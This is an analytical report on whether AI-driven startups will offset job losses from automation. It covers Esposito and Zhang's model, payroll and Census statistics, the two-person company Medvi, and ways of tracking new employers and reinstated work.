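The result changes sign at a value of about 0.7, and the available evidence isn't precise enough to show whether the true value is above or below that. Esposito and Zhang rely on studies of lottery winners, which found that for each extra dollar of unearned income, Swedes earned about 10 cents less and Americans about 50 cents less. A negative result could mean that people chose to work shorter weeks, rather than that they couldn't find work.

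The gain in hours also comes entirely from the assumption about founders. The improvement in computing alone would lower paid hours by 0.03% after 15 years, while the 25% reduction in the effort of starting a project would raise them by 0.30%. Esposito and Zhang chose the size of both changes to define a scenario, rather than estimating them from data. If AI reduces founders' effort by much less than 25%, the long-run gain could disappear.

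### What happened as computers spread

For historical evidence, Esposito and Zhang compared 84 American industries from 1978 to 1998. They rated each industry by how closely automation patents from the 1980s matched the jobs its workers did in 1980. They then followed two groups of firms, those that already had employees before 1977 and those that first hired in 1977 or later. The table shows the difference in employment associated with one standard deviation more exposure, among industries in the same broad sector. The figures are percentages of the industry's total employment in 1978, with standard errors in brackets:

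| Year | Older firms | Newer firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | −5.0 (1.8) | +0.8 (1.3) | −4.1 (2.1) |
| 1986 | −5.6 (3.1) | +2.8 (2.3) | −2.8 (3.8) |
| 1989 | −5.8 (4.6) | +5.6 (3.5) | −0.2 (5.8) |
| 1998 | −9.4 (6.6) | +5.9 (7.2) | −3.5 (9.8) |

The order fits the timing argument, since older firms in exposed industries fell behind early and newer firms had made up almost all of the difference by 1989. But the gain at newer firms was not statistically significant in any year, even at the 10% level. By 1998 the 95% margins of error were about 13 points for older firms and 14 for newer ones, larger than either estimate. The study describes the older firms' losses as precisely estimated through the 1980s, but only the 1982 and 1983 figures are significant at the 5% level.

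Those two years are a poor test of automation because they include a deep recession and its aftermath, and because even in 1984 only 25% of employed adults used a computer at work. The industries with the most automation patents may have been the ones the recession hurt most. Comparing industries within sectors doesn't fully solve this, since steel mills and bakeries both count as manufacturing. Leaving out manufacturing hardly changes the 1998 estimates, but the study doesn't report the same check for 1982.

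Other versions of the comparison weaken the case further. If every industry is given equal weight, the 1998 estimate for older firms changes from a loss to a gain, though the estimate is very imprecise. Using a measure of routine office work instead of patents shows no clear pattern for either group. Without the adjustment for sector, newer firms in exposed industries had significantly fewer jobs in 1998 rather than more.

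There is better evidence that hours can fall temporarily when technology improves. In *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004) measured technological progress in 29 American industries, excluding the effect of people and machines working harder in good times. Hours worked fell in the year technology improved and recovered over the next two years, while output barely changed at first.

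Basu and colleagues think the most likely reason is that firms are slow to cut their prices, so cheaper production doesn't raise sales at first. They cite a study of Italian firms in which only those that were slow to change their prices cut back on labor and other inputs. Some economists who treat the data on hours worked differently find that hours rise immediately, so the question isn't settled. If Basu and colleagues are right, their evidence supports the model's account of slow sales at existing firms, but it doesn't show that startups bring about the recovery.

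### Slow diffusion and no effect look alike

Esposito and Zhang found no clear link between AI exposure and job flows up to March 2026. The seven-year simulation is consistent with that result. If the seven years began with ChatGPT's release, paid hours would be lowest around September 2026 and would recover in the autumn of 2029. Even at the lowest point, the dip is only 0.23%, which is too small to detect in Esposito and Zhang's comparison of total employment across industries, where the margin of error is about two percentage points. They acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

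The payroll data therefore barely support the timing argument, although they don't contradict it. They are evidence against a sudden gain as large as the one in the simulation, because a 4.6% fall in paid hours within a year would have been hard to miss. A smaller sudden gain could still have gone unnoticed, especially during the recovery from the pandemic.

The seven-year period is based on adoption. The share of employed adults using generative AI for their job rose from 33% in mid-2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026, and 24% of American employer businesses were using AI by October 2026. These figures measure how many people and firms use AI, but not how much labor it saves them. The model also assumes a single 50% improvement, whereas AI tools have kept getting better. Each further improvement could start another round of labor savings before sales and new products had made up for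 the last one.

Measurement error could also hide an effect. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that measures of AI exposure conflict. If an index ranks industries inaccurately, a real effect will look smaller than it is.

Esposito and Zhang suggest looking within occupations, because they expect slow diffusion to appear first as weaker hiring of newcomers to exposed jobs. Researchers have found this pattern among young American workers, but AI may not be the only cause. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to decline after the Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT came out. Even clear evidence that AI weakened hiring would confirm only the losses, and the argument about startups depends on the gains that are supposed to follow.

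Some evidence suggests a different order. According to an article in ProMarket, American sectors more exposed to generative AI had large gains in output, employment and wages between 2017 and 2024. But those gains began well before most people had heard of ChatGPT, so something other than generative AI probably caused at least some of them.

### Which jobs the statistics count late

Jobs at new firms can also exist for some time before the statistics include them. The monthly American payroll figures come from a survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. Decker (2026) explains in *Measuring Payroll Employment* that a new establishment can't enter the sample for at least a year after its first hire.

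The survey misses closures too, because a business that has shut down doesn't answer it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Net Birth-Death Model*, the bureau lets the jobs lost at closed businesses offset most of the jobs missed at new ones. It then adds a forecast of the remaining difference, based on about five years of past data and, since early 2026, on current survey responses. This forecast added 412,000 jobs in October 2026, when total employment rose by 1,023,000 before seasonal adjustment. Decker found that in recent years the forecasts have made up well over half of published payroll gains.

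The monthly figures include an estimate for startups that relies heavily on how new firms hired in the past. The estimate could be too high for a while if AI has led new firms to hire less, or too low if AI has increased the number of new employers. The bureau corrects the figures once a year using unemployment insurance records. The preliminary correction for March 2026 lowered employment by 79,000, according to American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare*. That is a net figure for the whole economy, but it gives no sign that the survey missed a large number of startup jobs.

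The quarterly data that Esposito and Zhang used for the AI years come from those insurance records, which cover both new and old employers. The bureau published gains and losses for early 2026 together that October, so lost jobs did not appear before new ones. Another weakness of the data is that some of the openings may have little to do with startups in the usual sense. *New U.S. Business Establishments* (2026) found that by 2023 the bureau counted about 1.6 million more private establishments than the Census Bureau did, partly because it includes many more employers that provide services to elderly and disabled people.

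Delays are a bigger problem for work that isn't on a payroll, such as founders' own time and freelance projects. Esposito and Zhang simulated a delay averaging one to three years before hours in new activities enter the statistics. In the seven-year case, the apparent dip grew from 0.23% to between 0.6% and 1.0%, and the apparent recovery came after roughly 8 to 12 years instead of 7. They assumed the length of the delay, so these figures only illustrate how much a delay could matter.

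Esposito and Zhang also point to nonemployer businesses, whose number grew by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls gained 0.89 million jobs. The Census Bureau didn't publish the 2024 count until September 2026. They assume that each additional business took in the average $57,600, divide the total by average pay, and get the equivalent of about 1.3 million payroll jobs. That estimate is probably far too high, because new sidelines are likely to earn less than established businesses, and receipts have to cover expenses as well as the owner's income. The count also doesn't show how many of these businesses exist because of AI.

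### Human work by assumption

Every new product in the model creates some paid work. Checking a task performed by AI takes 20% of the time a person would need to do it, so labor per unit can't fall below a fifth of its original level even if AI performs every task. Each product also needs paid upkeep. The model assumes that new products use as much labor per unit as old ones, which probably overstates the labor they need, since Kim and Koning found that AI-native companies have about 25% fewer employees than comparable startups.

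Such assumptions also matter a great deal in other models. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labor's share of national income settles at about 40% if automation creates no new tasks for people and at about 60% if new tasks balance the automated ones. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, AI workers compete with people for job openings, so growth at a new firm may create openings that AI fills. When AI costs nearly as much as a person in that simulation, firms stop dismissing people and displace them only by not hiring them, which would be hard to see at existing firms.

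Esposito and Zhang work at micro1, a San Francisco company with a commercial interest in this question. Esposito is also at Northeastern University. The company began in 2022 with an AI recruiting tool and moved into training data for AI developers in 2024, according to AdExchanger's *Micro1 Wants Human Domain Experts To Profit From AI And LLMs*. It pays experts on contract to improve AI models' answers. micro1's *The AI platform for human intelligence* also advertises evaluation of AI agents, data for training robots, and simulated workplaces where models practice.

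On its website, micro1 predicts that human data will become a $1 trillion-a-year market and calls its network of experts the largest new category of work created by the AI economy. The company would benefit if people believed that AI creates a lot of human work and that payroll statistics miss much of it. The study cites this kind of contract work as an example of what payrolls leave out, but acknowledges that the amount is small compared with total employment.

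The company also profits from automation. Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, reports that it plans to spend $1 billion in a year on other companies' operational data, which it uses to train AI agents to carry out business tasks. These interests are a good reason for researchers without a stake in the answer to estimate the numbers that Esposito and Zhang had to choose, starting with how much effort AI saves founders. They don't make the equations wrong, and the study reports results that don't favor its argument.

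## Would startups still hire if AI could do most of the work?

Startups would keep hiring if their new products kept creating work that people do better than AI, or that customers and regulators insist that people do. If AI could do that work too, the number of startups could rise while the number of people they employ hardly grew. Esposito and Zhang's model rules this out by assuming that people will always spend some time checking what AI produces. In late 2026, AI is still worse than a good employee at open-ended professional work, but it is improving quickly, and nobody knows how long the model's assumption will hold.

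### Where the two arguments part

The argument that startups will keep creating jobs is that AI lowers the cost of developing and selling things, so founders bring out products that weren't worth making before. Those products create new tasks, some of which people do better than machines. New firms hire for these tasks because they have no existing staff to reassign.

Some evidence supports each step. AI-native companies made up over 40% of the recent startups Bena and colleagues examined, and startups in industries exposed to AI employed slightly more people in the occupations where AI is most useful. But these startups were founded between 2020 and 2024, so their hiring shows that people had an advantage in the new work when AI was much weaker than it is now.

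The opposing argument is that AI will lead to new products, and these will bring new tasks, but people won't do those tasks. A startup that launched a new kind of software in 2015 needed people to sell it, help customers and fix faults, because no machine could. If AI can do all of that from launch, a startup never has to hire.

Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, consider AI that surpasses people in most intellectual work and is easy to copy. They treat intelligence as something a firm buys, like labor or machinery, and ask what happens as its price approaches zero. Some people could then find it hard to earn a wage from knowledge work. But firms would also have a reason to use AI to devise new tasks for people, and the chapter leaves open how many such tasks there would be and how soon. It proposes questions for research and makes no forecasts. (Chatterji was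 OpenAI's chief economist when it appeared, though OpenAI did not support the work.)

So the disagreement is about whether people keep an advantage in the new tasks. The formula for labor per unit, 1 − (1 − v) × a, shows how much depends on this. Here a is the share of tasks that AI takes over, and v is the share of a person's time that checking still takes. The table gives the growth in output, including output of new products, that would keep paid hours at their old level:

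| Share of time that checking takes | If AI does 90% of tasks | If AI does every task |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 2% | 8.5 times | 50 times |
| None | 10 times | No amount is enough |

Esposito and Zhang assume 20%, so fivefold growth would always be enough. With 2%, the economy would need fiftyfold growth, and no plausible number of startups could supply it.

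*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models AI taking over increasingly complex tasks and finds a similar dividing line for wages. Wages can rise forever if there is no limit to how complex human work can become and automation is slow enough, but they collapse if there is a limit and AI reaches it. Startups might still hire after such a collapse, because they could afford more people at lower pay, but the number of jobs would then be a poor measure of how well workers were doing.

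Very capable AI could also reduce the number of startups. Chatterji and colleagues point out that a founder who runs a company with AI workers will probably face competitors who can do the same at almost no cost. Someone who expects ten copies of a product within a month has little reason to launch it. They also mention the more hopeful possibility that AI produces more business ideas than there are other resources to pursue. If people are among those scarce resources, wages and employment could rise.

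### What AI can do in late 2026

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. In March 2025, that task length was about an hour. It has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and another year at that pace would bring it to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

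These are largely software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. A 50% success rate is good enough when a program can test the result, because a startup can discard the failures and try again. It is much less useful for negotiating a lease, where there may be only one attempt and nobody can be sure afterward whether the terms were good. Chatterji and colleagues argue that firms can most easily delegate tasks with a clear, measurable objective, so the remaining limits on production may be in work that AI affects least.

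In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness if they have to check their own work.

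This is good evidence that people still have an advantage in research and analysis, but a startup may not need work that good. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. A founder who can't afford an analyst may be choosing between an AI report that is 82% as good and no report.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In the earlier email example, the employee's checking accounted for $6 of the $8 cost, so a 13-fold fall in the price of AI would reduce the total only to about $6.15, while halving the checking time would reduce it to $5. More reliable AI, which needs less checking, is therefore a bigger threat to the remaining jobs than cheaper AI.

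### Medvi, the two-person company

In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that one person using AI would build a company worth over $1 billion. The best-known candidate is Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online. According to PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs*, Matthew Gallagher started it in September 2024 with $20,000 and no employees. Its sales in 2025 were $401 million, and its only hire has been Gallagher's brother. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, says the *Times* had access to the company's accounts and reported projected sales of $1.8 billion for 2026. These figures don't show that Medvi is worth $1 billion, particularly as its right to sell some of its products is in doubt.

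PYMNTS compares Medvi with Hims & Hers, an older company in the same business that had 2,442 employees and sales of $2.4 billion, or about $983,000 per employee. At that ratio Medvi would have needed about 408 employees in 2025.

AI did some of the work those people would have done. Gallagher used ChatGPT, Claude and Grok for code and advertising copy, other AI tools for images and video, and a synthetic voice for talking to customers. But Medvi also bought a great deal from other companies. Its net profit was 16.2% of sales, or about $65 million, which leaves about $336 million in costs that two employees can hardly account for. If 12% of that money paid wages, at $100,000 a job, it would support about 400 jobs elsewhere. The real number is unknown, and Hims & Hers also buys from other companies, so comparing the two companies' employee counts is a poor way to measure how much human work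 is behind their sales.

OpenLoop Health and CareValidate provided Medvi's doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. Medvi also used contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies. *The MEDVi Files* (Keeler, 2026) describes court filings in which The Offer, a Canadian marketing company, says it brought Medvi "tens of millions of dollars" of revenue a month in return for a fee per customer. Medvi's sales averaged about $33 million a month in 2025, so if the claim is true, one outside company was responsible for most of Medvi's sales. The Offer was suing over unpaid invoices, so it had a reason to stress its importance. In April 2026, after Medvi and The Offer had stopped working together, Gallagher told *Business Insider* that perhaps 30% of Medvi's advertising went through affiliates, outside marketers who earn a commission.

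Outsourcing therefore explains Medvi's small staff as much as AI does. A lawsuit against OpenLoop lists at least a dozen nearly identical online shops that the company supplied. According to the complaint, these shops needed no stock, pharmacy license or medical staff of their own. A founder could have run such a shop with very few employees before ChatGPT, though probably not as quickly or at this scale.

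Some of the growth may also have come from misleading customers. Medvi sells compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves. Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding* reports that on February 20, 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent warning letters to 30 companies selling such drugs. Moon, Alkire and Close list Medvi among them. The FDA objected to claims that falsely implied it had approved or evaluated the drugs. Medvi responded that it had never received a letter and that the website in question belonged to a marketing affiliate. Buntz notes that the FDA addressed the letter to Medvi's legal company and used Medvi's email address.

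In early April Buntz also found more than 5,000 active Facebook and Instagram ads for Medvi, many in the names of doctors who apparently don't exist. Gallagher said Medvi's policy was to disclose any AI or actor portraying a doctor, or not to use them, and that the company worked to take down affiliates' ads that broke this rule.

Medvi's business also depends on an exception in the law. Pharmacies generally can't copy approved drugs except in certain circumstances, such as a shortage. By February 2025 the FDA had declared the shortages of the two main weight-loss drugs over. Many sellers then added ingredients such as vitamin B12 to argue that their products weren't copies, but in April 2026 the FDA said that such mixtures may still count as copies. It sent the industry 25 more warning letters in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1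 Copycats* (2026).

Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* concludes that the story "doesn't stand up to careful scrutiny". This is a fair judgment of the claim that AI replaced hundreds of employees, but Medvi's sales may well be real. Companies with larger staffs also face legal trouble. Hughes (2026) reports in *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices* that the Federal Trade Commission sued Hims & Hers, Medvi's much larger rival, in July over claims the company calls baseless.

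Medvi is also a single, extreme case. The AI-native startups that Kim and Koning studied had about 25% fewer employees than comparable companies, which is a large reduction but far smaller than having two people do the work of 400. WhatsApp was similarly exceptional in 2014, and most startups never came to resemble it.

### What keeps people employed, and by whom

The work Medvi bought from other companies is a good guide to what AI couldn't take over. American law requires a licensed clinician to prescribe these drugs, and somebody has to prepare and ship them. Medvi reported 250,000 customers at the end of 2025. If each received one order a month, and each order took a pharmacy worker five minutes, the work would take 250,000 hours a year, or about 125 full-time jobs. Better advertising software would raise that number by bringing in more orders. Robots could lower it, but they are easier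 to justify at a large pharmacy than at a new one.

Chatterji and colleagues draw on an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to list other limits on what intelligence alone can achieve, including the speed of the outside world, the need for data and the constraints that people impose. For instance, a startup with a brilliant medical device still has to wait for trial results and needs staff to look after the patients in the trial.

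Customers' trust in human experts is a less certain protection for jobs. The invented doctors in Medvi's advertisements suggest that customers wanted real doctors, and that AI can imitate the signs people use to recognize them. If customers can't tell the difference, their preference for human expertise protects jobs only where regulators punish the deception.

Hiring for sales is uncertain too. Founders who use AI heavily report hiring for business development, sales, marketing and customer service, which suggests that growing companies still want people to deal with customers. But Medvi handled part of that work with AI and paid affiliates to do much of the rest.

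Even if these limits mean that people are still needed, the startup itself may not employ them. Medvi's clinicians work through OpenLoop, so official statistics would not count their jobs as Medvi's. Some of these jobs may still be at other young companies, since OpenLoop is itself venture-backed. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that employees who know how a particular firm works could become especially valuable, because they can give AI the context it lacks. That would do more to keep staff at established companies than to make new ones hire, since the founder of a new company usually knows the most about it.

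### Dependence on suppliers

A startup with few employees relies heavily on its suppliers, and many AI-native startups depend on other companies' AI models. Chatterji and colleagues warn that if a few companies control the most capable AI, they will raise costs and lower profit margins for the firms that use it.

Higher AI prices could reduce or increase a startup's staff. Suppose a startup has sales of $1 million and spends $700,000 on five employees and $200,000 on AI, leaving a profit of $100,000. If the AI company raises its price by half, the profit disappears. The startup may then dismiss someone to save money, or it may use less AI and hire someone to do the work, because people have become cheaper by comparison.

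According to Epoch AI's figures, the cost of using AI with a fixed level of ability has been falling so far. But a startup whose competitors have switched to the newest model may have to do the same, and then it doesn't get the full saving.

Medvi's experience shows that other suppliers can be just as risky. In August 2025 a direct competitor bought The Offer's business, including nearly a year of data on Medvi's customers and the cost of winning them. In January 2026 someone broke into OpenLoop's systems and claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients. By April, OpenLoop faced two active lawsuits, according to Axios (2026). A company that depends on others for its medical care and much of its marketing can grow very fast, but it can't easily replace either if something goes wrong. Hiring its own staff is one way to reduce that risk, but it is expensive.

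### What founders and executives expect

Founders who use AI heavily tend to say it makes them hire more. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *Startups are Using AI to Create* (2025) reports on a survey that Mercury, a financial technology company, conducted of 1,500 early-stage companies. Of the startups that had adopted AI to a significant extent, 79% said they were hiring more because of it. AI adopters were also three times more likely to be expanding their teams.

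The Center campaigns for policies that favor startups, and Mercury sits on its corporate advisory council along with Amazon and Meta, which is a reason for caution. A more basic problem with the question is that founders can't observe how many people they would have hired without AI. A fast-growing startup can afford both AI and new staff, so it might go from 10 employees to 14 and credit AI, when it would have reached 15 without AI. The survey result is therefore compatible with Gupta and colleagues' finding that exposed startups have about 3% fewer employees than they otherwise would.

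*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 734 financial executives in late 2025. The main survey was run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, none of which sells AI or services to startups. Executives at companies with 500 or more employees expected AI to reduce their staff by an average of 0.7% in 2026. Those at smaller companies expected an increase of 0.08%, or about a hundredth of a job at a startup with 12 employees.

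Half of the companies said that AI would not replace any roles, while 44% described at least some replacement. After weighting the answers to represent the whole economy, Baslandze and colleagues estimate a loss of about 502,000 jobs in 2026 (95% confidence interval 262,000 to 741,000), or less than 0.4% of all jobs. The executives also expected a shift from clerical to technical work by 2028, with most of the clerical losses at large companies and most of the technical gains at small ones.

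If these expectations are right, AI will move some employment from large companies to smaller ones. But the survey counts a company with 400 employees as small whether it is two years old or 50, so we can learn little about startups from it. The executives also answered before most of the past year's improvement in AI, and they forecast total employment only through 2026.

Citadel Securities, a trading firm, expects the growth in new businesses to make up for their smaller staffs. According to PYMNTS, Citadel's July 2026 research note shows that business applications have risen 24% since ChatGPT's release, while the median startup raising its first substantial investment went from five employees to four. With four employees each instead of five, 25% more firms would be needed to employ the same number of people, so the two figures nearly match. But they describe different businesses, since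 most applicants never hire anyone and few resemble a company with professional investors. The drop in the median also came in the first quarter of 2023, which is very soon for ChatGPT to be the cause, and Citadel mentions rising interest rates.

PYMNTS describes the missing fifth job as deferred until the company is large enough to need more human judgment. That reasonably described AI's effect on hiring in 2023, but it will stay accurate only if AI's judgment improves more slowly than the companies grow.

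### Should governments support startups for the sake of jobs?

The Center for American Entrepreneurship says that startups are responsible for "virtually all net new job creation". It cites its survey results in asking Congress to pass the Small Business Technological Advancement Act, which would confirm that small businesses can use government-backed loans to buy AI tools and training. It also wants consistent national rules on matters such as data privacy and intellectual property.

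The claim about net job creation is mostly a result of how the statistics define a new firm, and it describes an average from before generative AI. It doesn't show that an additional startup today will create as many jobs as one did in 2005. Suppose a government gives $50,000 each to 100 startups that wouldn't otherwise exist. If they employ 400 people in total after five years, the program has cost $12,500 per job. If the same 100 startups employ only 50 people, it has cost $100,000 per job.

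Loans for AI tools are an especially unreliable way to create jobs. A restaurant might borrow to buy scheduling software and use the savings to open a second kitchen, or it might use the software to avoid hiring a manager. Either could be a good use of the money, but a lender can't tell in advance which the restaurant will do. A subsidy tied to payroll would reward hiring more directly. But it would also pay for jobs that companies were going to create anyway, and it could lead founders to hire people for work that AI does better.

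Governments also have reasons besides jobs to support startups. Startups can introduce new products, force older companies to lower their prices and spread new technology, none of which requires a large staff. If AI comes to do most of the work, those benefits could grow while the argument based on jobs gets weaker. Governments would then have to judge a startup program by whether customers gained something they wouldn't otherwise have had, which is harder to measure than the number of people hired.

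Cities and states have a further problem, because a startup's suppliers may be anywhere. Medvi began in Los Angeles, but OpenLoop is in Des Moines, Iowa, and The Offer is Canadian. A local grant to a company organized like Medvi could support a fair number of jobs, but hardly any of them might be in the city or state that paid for it.

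## How can the change be tracked over time?

US statistics count applications for new businesses within weeks, but they take about three years to show whether the applicants hired anyone. Data from payroll companies and online profiles give earlier evidence on hiring, though only for some firms. The first official counts of how many 2024 applicants became employers should appear in late 2027. The first five-year results for firms that opened entirely after ChatGPT's release aren't due until about 2031.

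### From application to closure

Suppose a founder applies for a tax number in June 2026, builds a prototype over the summer, sells $5,000 of software in the autumn and hires one person in May 2027. The application is one of the 531,423 in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026), which came out on July 9. No official series records the prototype.

The later dates assume that the agencies keep to their recent timetables. Because of its autumn sales, the firm will be included in the count of nonemployer firms due in about September 2028. The first hire will appear as an opening in Business Employment Dynamics in January 2028, but the bureau's count of applicants who became employers won't include this founder until about November 2029. The BDS counts employees each March, so it will list the firm as new in its March 2028 figures, due in autumn 2030. If the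 firm survives, its five-year result will come out in 2035.

The main American sources cover different stages:

| Source | What it records | Usual delay | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Formation Statistics | Applications and first payrolls | About two weeks for applications, three years or more for first payrolls | Anything between the two; most applicants never hire |
| Business Dynamics Statistics | First hires, growth and closures, by age of firm | About two and a half years | Firms without employees; firms that open and close between two Marches |
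| Business Employment Dynamics | Openings, expansions, contractions and closings | About seven months | Mostly counts establishments, so it includes new branches of old firms |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Jobs and pay, by age of firm | Several months or more, depending on the state | Number of firms; founders who take no salary |
| Nonemployer Statistics | Number and sales of firms without employees | 16 to 21 months | Owners' hours; whether the business is a sideline |
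| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | AI use at employer firms | Weeks | Nonemployer firms; how much labor AI saves |
| Payroll companies | First hires, growth and pay | Weeks to months | Firms that aren't customers |
| Online profiles | Job titles and moves between employers | About a month | People without profiles; whether a founder is paid |

A change in a survey question can be mistaken for a change in the economy. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services. According to Esposito and Zhang, 3.7% of employer firms said yes in September 2023 and 10% in October 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share was immediately 17%. It reached 24% by October 2026. Most of the seven-point jump between October and November 2025 probably came from the new wording, so a chart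 that joins answers to the two questions would be misleading.

Surveys of founders can cover the period between the application and the first hire. *2026 New Business Formation* (Terrazas, 2026) reports a survey by the payroll company Gusto of 1,051 people who started a business in 2025. Of these, 60% said AI helped them launch, double the share two years earlier, but only 3% said they probably wouldn't have started without it. If those answers are accurate and the founders are typical, AI raised the number of new businesses by about 3%.

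That is close to the 3.8% that Bena and colleagues estimated from applications, but the survey answers also include any effect that all industries share. Founders may misjudge what they would have done without AI.

### Projections of new employers

The U.S. Census Bureau's model for projecting new employers estimates each applicant's chance of running a payroll within four quarters from answers on the tax form, which cover matters such as the type of company, its industry and the date planned for paying first wages. The bureau then adds up the chances:

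projected new employers = chance for applicant 1 + chance for applicant 2 + … + chance for the last applicant

If 1,000 applicants each have a 30% chance of becoming employers, the model projects 300 new employers. If AI leads a fifth of those 300 to manage without staff, only 240 hire anyone. The projection stays at 300 because the applicants filled in the form as they would have before.

The model's predictions do change when applicants' answers change. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports an analysis by the stock exchange company Nasdaq, which found that applications from one-person firms had risen by more than 20% since early 2025. If these founders say on the form that they don't plan to hire, the model will give them a low chance of becoming employers. The error comes from founders who give the same answers as earlier applicants but then behave differently.

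One can check for such a change by comparing the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formations Within Four Quarters*, which counts the applicants who actually started a payroll, with the U.S. Census Bureau's *Projected Business Formations Within Four Quarters*. Adding up the monthly figures gives:

| Year of application | Actual new employers | Projected new employers | Actual ÷ projected |
|---|---|---|---|
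| 2015 | 294,000 | 232,000 | 1.27 |
| 2019 | 281,000 | 242,000 | 1.16 |
| 2021 | 317,000 | 308,000 | 1.03 |
| 2022 | 298,000 | 295,000 | 1.01 |
| 2023 | 292,000 | 304,000 | 0.96 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the projection rose by 3%, but the actual number fell by 2%.

The projections for 2021 to 2023 add up to 907,074, and the actual counts to 906,601. This close match suggests that the U.S. Census Bureau fitted the current model to those three years, just as an earlier version used applications from 2013 to 2015. If so, the last column compares each year's applicants with people who gave similar answers in 2021 to 2023. Applicants in 2015 were 27% more likely to hire, and those in 2023 were 4% less likely.

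Most of that decline came before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the main cause. The projections for 2026 could therefore be too high even if AI has had no effect on hiring. If the ratio kept falling at its 2021–2023 pace, it would be about 0.85 in 2026, and October's applications would produce about 24,000 new employers instead of the projected 27,867. A better test of AI's part in the decline is whether the ratio falls further in sectors more exposed to AI than in others. The U.S. Census Bureau publishes actual counts for individual sectors, such as information.

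The U.S. Census Bureau's *Spliced Business Formations Within Four Quarters* joins actual counts through December 2023 to projections from January 2024, with no visible step where they meet, so readers can easily compare the two without noticing. The series' monthly average rises by 16% between 2023 and the first ten months of 2026, whereas using projections for both periods gives a rise of 11%.

The projections also change a lot after publication. In January 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau projected 30,438 new employers from the December 2025 applications. By November it had cut the figure by 13%, to 26,395. The bureau had updated its industry codes and made other changes in the meantime, so the cut is weak evidence of any effect from AI. The bureau publishes no margin of error for the projections, though it says it will consider doing so.

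Other forecasts rely on a similar link between applications and later activity. The Richmond Fed's *Application accepted business formation boom continues* notes that applications and new establishments have historically moved together, and concludes that the rise in applications since early 2025 will probably lead to new businesses. This may well be right about the number of businesses, but it is a weaker guide to jobs because AI could change how many people each business hires.

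### Businesses without employees

The United States had 30.4 million nonemployer firms in 2023, with total sales of $1.75 trillion. Esposito and Zhang report that the number of these firms had grown by an average of 2.7% a year since 2012 and by 2.1% in 2023. In 2024 it rose by 5.1%, or 1.56 million, to about 32 million. Growth at the earlier average rate would have added about 820,000 firms, some 740,000 fewer.

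An industry breakdown would help show whether AI was responsible. If the number of self-employed drivers grew as fast as the number of self-employed programmers, AI would be an unlikely explanation. Replacing an employee with a contractor can also add a nonemployer firm and remove a payroll job, even though nobody has started a business in the usual sense.

The number of firms in each sales bracket would be a better guide than average sales to whether the additional firms are sidelines. If the 740,000 additional firms had sales of only $10,000 each, they would lower the average by about 2%, which ordinary inflation could easily offset.

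Following the same businesses over time, as Fairlie and colleagues did with tax records, would be better still. Repeating their work for firms founded since 2019 would show whether one-person firms become employers as often as they used to.

### Paid hours gained and lost

Even perfect counts of firms and employees wouldn't show whether new work is replacing the work that AI takes over. Esposito and Zhang propose a measure for this, the net reinstatement ratio:

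net reinstatement ratio = paid hours in new activities ÷ paid hours displaced from existing work

The ratio divides the paid hours that new activities have added by the paid hours that automation has removed, both counted from the same starting year. If AI removes 1,000 hours a week of customer support and new products require 800 hours of other paid work, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio above one means that new activities have added more hours than automation has removed. The added hours exclude founders' unpaid time but include new activities at old companies, so researchers would have to break them down by age of firm to find out how much startups contribute.

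Nobody can calculate the ratio for AI yet. As a historical analogue, Esposito and Zhang use job titles in 306 American occupations between 1990 and 2018. If a tenth of an occupation's titles in 2018 were new, they count a tenth of its labor as new work. This gives the equivalent of 32.4 million full-time workers, or 20% of all labor in 2018. They then divide by two different measures of loss:

| Measure of loss, 1990–2018 | Loss (millions of full-time workers) | Ratio |
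|---|---|---|
| Shortfall compared with growth in total employment | 29.6 | 1.09 |
| Actual fall in employment | 11.1 | 2.92 |

For example, if an occupation grew from 100,000 workers to 110,000 while total employment grew by 30%, it would have needed 130,000 workers to keep pace. Its shortfall is 20,000, even though it gained 10,000 workers.

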